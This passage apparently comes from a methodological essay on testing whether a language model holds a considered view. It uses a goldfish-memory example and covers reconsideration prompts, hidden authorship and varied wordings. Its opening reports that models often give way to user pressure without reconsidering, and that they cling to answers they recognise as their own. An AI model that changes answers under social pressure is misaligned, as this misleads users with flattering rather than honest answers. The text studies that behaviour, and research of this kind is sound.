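When a model is asked to reconsider an answer, the user should express no opinion and make no appeals at any stage, because models often give way under pressure without reconsidering. It also matters to hide who wrote the answer, because *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* found that models tend to keep an answer when they can see it is their own.

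Testing more wordings matters more than repeating the same ones, since a model can look consistent under a single prompt, as Riasat's gene lists showed. Researchers should also save some wordings until the end, to check whether the model reaches the same view from phrasings not used in earlier rounds.

A commitment theorist has a strong case that the model endorses "months" if its answers settle on "months" from every starting point, the training schedules are based on goldfish remembering for months, and good evidence to the contrary can still change the answer. An initial "seconds" then looks like a slip. If the model instead returns to whichever answer it started with, it has no single considered view, however well it argues for both. And if the answers settle on "months" but the schedules aren't based on that figure, or no evidence can change the answer, the model may only be repeating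 a fixed reply.
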